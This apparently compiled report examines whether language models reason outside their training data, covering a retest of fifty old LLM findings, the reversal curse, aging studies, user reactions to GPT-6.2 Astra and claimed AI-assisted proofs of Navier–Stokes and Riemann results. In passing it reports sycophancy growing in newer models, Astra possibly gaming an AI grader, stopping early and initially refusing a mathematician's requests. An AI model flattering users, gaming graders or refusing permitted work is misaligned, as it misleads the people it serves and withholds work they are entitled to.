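| Zahavy | Researcher at Google DeepMind | 2026 | Language models cannot make the abductive "jump" to new axioms | OOD reasoning in its most extreme form |
| Sutskever | Head of SSI | November 2025 | Models "generalize dramatically worse than people" | Mostly sample efficiency and reliability |
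| Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | February 2026 | Computing power, data and training time matter more than clever methods | How to improve models |
| Brockman | President of OpenAI | September 2026 | He personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI | General ability |
| Karpathy | Former OpenAI researcher | 2024 | Some things work extremely well and others "fail catastrophically" | Reliability across tasks |
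| Karpathy | Former OpenAI researcher | 2026 | Models do well on what was "part of the RL" and struggle outside the data distribution | OOD reasoning |
| Tworek | Recently left OpenAI | 2026 | Models have no good mechanism for updating their beliefs after failure | Learning after deployment |
| Ho | Recently left OpenAI | 2026 | Models generalize poorly because training data are lacking | OOD reasoning |

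The claim is accurate for some individuals. Karpathy and Ho, who have both worked at OpenAI, say that models struggle where training data are missing. But neither spoke for the company, and Ho now sells a remedy for this problem.

It is much less accurate for the companies themselves. Google's statements of 2023 and 2025 come closest to an official admission, but they concern difficult kinds of reasoning, not unfamiliar problems, and the later cards omit them. They also aren't evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic believes, and OpenAI's announcement of Astra suggests the opposite.

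The word "central" has even less support. Sutskever calls poor generalization fundamental, but he was raising money to compete with the large developers and criticizing their methods. Anyone who quotes him as evidence that "frontier labs" acknowledge the problem should mention that.

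## Old failures retested and open mathematical problems attempted, 2026

Experimental findings go out of date as quickly as quotations do. GPT-4's trouble with base-9 arithmetic dates from 2023, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced most of the models in the 2025 puzzle dispute several times. In November 2026, two Stanford researchers published the first broad check of which old findings still hold.

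### Fifty findings on twenty models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers. The set includes small and large models, with open and closed weights, released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*.

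For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original set-up on every model and fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the model's release date. They then divided the effect the line gives for 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it is gone. They counted a finding as expired if the ratio was one fifth or less.

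| Verdict | Share of the 50 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 44% | Miscounting letters, errors in other number bases, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 34% | The reversal curse, questions that need two facts, instructions spread over several turns |
| Persists | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 6% | Judging one's own text too kindly, praising what the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

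Most of the findings disappeared or became much weaker within 15 months of publication. According to UA.News, models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems about six weeks after a paper described the behavior, while a tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

A finding can count as "expired" even if the failure persists in a weaker form. GPT-4's accuracy at two-digit addition fell by about 60 percentage points between base 10 and base 9. If that were the original effect, a trend line showing a 12-point drop today would still count as expired, and individual models on the panel could do much worse than the line. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, compared with 17 of the other 41, but nine cases are too few to show that reasoning failures fade faster than the rest.

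The reason the failures went away is less clear. The retest used the original prompts, which had been public for at least several months, and often for years, before the newest models came out. A model may count the r's in "strawberry" correctly because it has learned to count letters, or because so many people have written about that one word. Developers may also have added sums in base 9 to the training data. Distinguishing a general improvement from a narrow fix would require testing models on a close variant of each old problem, like the one that Nezhurina and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama failed.

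The retest establishes how current models perform on these tasks, but not why. It does rule out the claim that letter counting or base arithmetic is beyond language models in general.

### The reversal curse in newer models

The reversal curse is the most interesting of the failures that remain, because experiments with known training data had already traced it to how models learn facts. Queen and Zou list it among the "structural limits" that have weakened but still exist. They also list two-hop questions, such as where a film's director was born, when the model learned from separate texts who directed the film and where that person was born.

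A study by Google researchers suggests what the failure looks like in stronger models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google*, the researchers distinguished whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall it. Models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. One cause was word order. If the training text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a model can more easily name the club when asked about the band than the band when asked about the club. Rephrasing the question made little difference. When given several options, the models could recognize the answer they had been unable to produce.

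When the models could reason before answering, the share of facts they failed to recall fell to 11–12%. In a chain of thought, a model can go through candidates until one looks right, which makes a recall question more like multiple choice. This may also explain part of the pattern in the retest. A model can write out every step of counting letters or adding in base 9. If it learned a fact in the opposite direction from the question, it has no such steps to follow and can only guess until one of its guesses brings the fact up.

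Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are both from 2025. Queen and Zou's panel, which runs to September 2026, still shows the effect, so later training has reduced but not eliminated it.

### Studies of last year's models

Papers about language models often describe systems that were already old when the paper appeared. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which authors post without waiting for reviewers. But in three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old.

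In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Only seven identified the exact version tested, though a company can change what runs behind a name like "ChatGPT" without changing the name. Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety, and no second person checked the selection, so the figures are not an estimate for the whole field.

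*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a typical case. A study published in *PLOS One* in April 2026 concluded that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, but the only AI it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Turner thinks the study is sound, and its authors acknowledge the limitation, but its conclusion is about AI in general. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life" (*AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, 2026).

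Part of Iacono's remedy is to report results in the past tense, with the model and date. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" may be false by the time anyone reads it. He expects scores and rankings to go out of date soonest, while a pattern of errors may persist even after the score changes.

Results from experiments on small networks with known training data hardly go out of date, because they show what a given kind of training produces. Anyone who trains Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks on SCAN in the original way should still see them fail the "jump" test. Inferences from such networks to commercial models, however, may become outdated.

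An old failure can also keep causing harm after new models rarely make it. A 2023 study found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Queen and Zou report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent citations. Yet Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

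### Mistakes that users still report

Anuradha Weeraman's question was whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away. The answers are much weaker evidence than a retest on 20 models, because they came from one question and a handful of consumer chatbots whose makers have since released newer models. A correct answer from a newer model would not prove much either, because newspapers have printed the question and explained the trick.

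The car-repair question is still a good one. It uses familiar words and requires only one inference, that the car has to be there for anyone to repair it. The combination is unusual because a question about walking or driving a short distance is nearly always about moving the person, not the vehicle. If that explains the mistake, models that now answer the car question correctly should fail on similar ones, such as whether to row across a pond or walk round it when returning a borrowed boat to the far side. A few dozen such questions, mixed with ordinary travel questions so that "take the vehicle" is not always right, would show how common the failure is and whether it persists.

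Reports on OpenAI's newest large model describe a similar contrast on a bigger scale. GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 100% with the one adapted to its memory, up from 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The newsletter thezvi, which collected users' reactions, nevertheless describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. One user said it finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. The media company Every, where a team of 30 tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tested Astra switched to it, and that it stopped too early when asked to build a complete piece of software.

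These are impressions from people who chose to write in, and they disagree with one another. Some of the trouble was unrelated to reasoning. One mathematician found that the model refused his requests at first and became useful after an update. The newsletter also suggests that training may have pushed Astra toward answers an AI grader would rate highly, which would be a fault in what the training rewarded and could occur on familiar tasks. Overall, the complaints still fit Karpathy's argument about checkable tasks, since a program can verify a proof but not whether an answer was what somebody had in mind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do to make the models "nice to work with".

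### OpenAI's claim about fluids

Mathematics research offers the opposite kind of evidence. Any benchmark score may be inflated because the training data contained something close to the test. Unsolved problems rule out the worst form of this, since there is no solution to copy.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid such as water:

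∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the constant density), ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether the equations can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's claim is about the forced version, in which f is not zero.

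On the same day, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released papers of their own. The papers show that some equations of fluid flow can fail after a finite time when a smooth outside force is applied. A dispute over credit followed, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

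OpenAI says its agents produced the result, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much of the work the agents did. In late November, the Hindustan Times still described the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven problems to have been solved. The near-simultaneous papers also suggest that the problem had come within reach, and Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall". Whatever its mathematical worth, the claim is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about unfamiliar problems.

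### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's next announcement is much stronger evidence, because outsiders have checked the result. On 20 November 2026 he posted a four-page note stating that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

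The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to x, and the hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the formula's error never grows much faster than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to one trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Nobody had proved that the error stays within that growth limit as x increases indefinitely.

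Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where objects similar to polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses differentiation. A polynomial such as x³ has a derivative, 3x², but a whole number such as 27 does not, so the method does not carry over directly. Alpöge says that he found a substitute in a chain of transformations known as theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the length is the square root of a quantity that the note calls X.

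The work took about six weeks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start to 6 October and the decisive combination of methods to 15 November. One day later the argument covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original hypothesis to a family of related functions. Alpöge writes that he set the direction and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used there, and he warns that his description of it, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

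There is no readable proof yet. Alpöge released about 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. People have to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the author has not added an unproved assumption, because Lean cannot check either.

Within a day, on 21 November, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis are correct. One of the checkers, Sutherland, compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through separately written checking programs, which accepted it. He also confirmed that it uses no axioms beyond the three that Lean users normally allow. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves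 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, points out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its* (2026) also quotes the Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist James Maynard, who was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from an AI and that no human yet fully understands it.

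The checks establish that the theorem is true, but the only evidence of what Claude and the mathematician each contributed is the word of the mathematician himself, an Anthropic employee who made his announcement the day after the company's shares began trading. His account is candid about his own limits, and it would be odd for a mathematician to understate his part in such a famous proof. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because he used an internal version of the model.

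### Whether a new theorem counts as OOD reasoning

The case that it does is fairly simple. No training text contained the proof, since nobody had one, and experts did not think one was close. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had suggested a month earlier that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. An argument this long could not have been found by chance. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude did some of the hardest work in an area where he could not have guided it, so his expertise does not explain those steps.

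The first objection is that a new answer does not make a problem out of distribution. Jelassi and colleagues' small transformers had no trouble adding five-digit numbers in combinations they had not seen, and proving a new theorem might be a similar task on a vastly larger scale. Journals and textbooks cover number theory densely, theta lifts and determinants are established tools, and Mathlib is a large library of checked arguments in the same language that Claude had to write. On this view, Claude combined an enormous number of familiar steps in an order that nobody had tried.

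The objection that these results only recombine familiar skills is partly right, but such recombination is compositional generalization, a form of OOD reasoning that the models in the OMEGA experiments were bad at. Mathematicians also recombine known methods, and if that disqualified a result, almost no theorem would count as new reasoning.

A better objection is that a correct proof of 17 million lines is weak evidence that the model is reliable on its own, because Lean checked its work during the search. Suppose that a proof has 1,000 intermediate results, or lemmas, and that a model proves each of them correctly one time in five. Without a checker, an attempt at the whole proof would almost never succeed, because all 1,000 lemmas would have to be right at once. If Lean checks each lemma, the model can retry the ones that fail, and it needs about five attempts at each, or 5,000 in total.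 Most unfamiliar problems outside mathematics and programming have no such checker.

But the calculation takes the list of lemmas as given. Lean can reject a bad proof of a lemma, but it can't determine whether the lemma is worth proving. For 167 years, nobody had chosen a route that solved the problem. Alpöge chose the starting point, and by his account Claude chose much of the rest. It would be useful to know how many routes Claude tried first, because one good choice in ten would suggest a grasp of the problem, while one in ten million would suggest a search that happened to be feasible with the available computing power.

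The result has little bearing on Zahavy's claim that language models cannot invent the axioms of a new theory. The proof uses accepted axioms, so in his terms it is deduction, at which he expected models to excel. One could reply that finding the right intermediate idea in a long proof is a kind of abduction, since the solver has to guess what would make the conclusion follow. Number theorists will be able to judge whether the Riemann proof contains such an idea, or only a very long assembly of known ones, once Alpöge or somebody else has turned the code into a human-readable argument.
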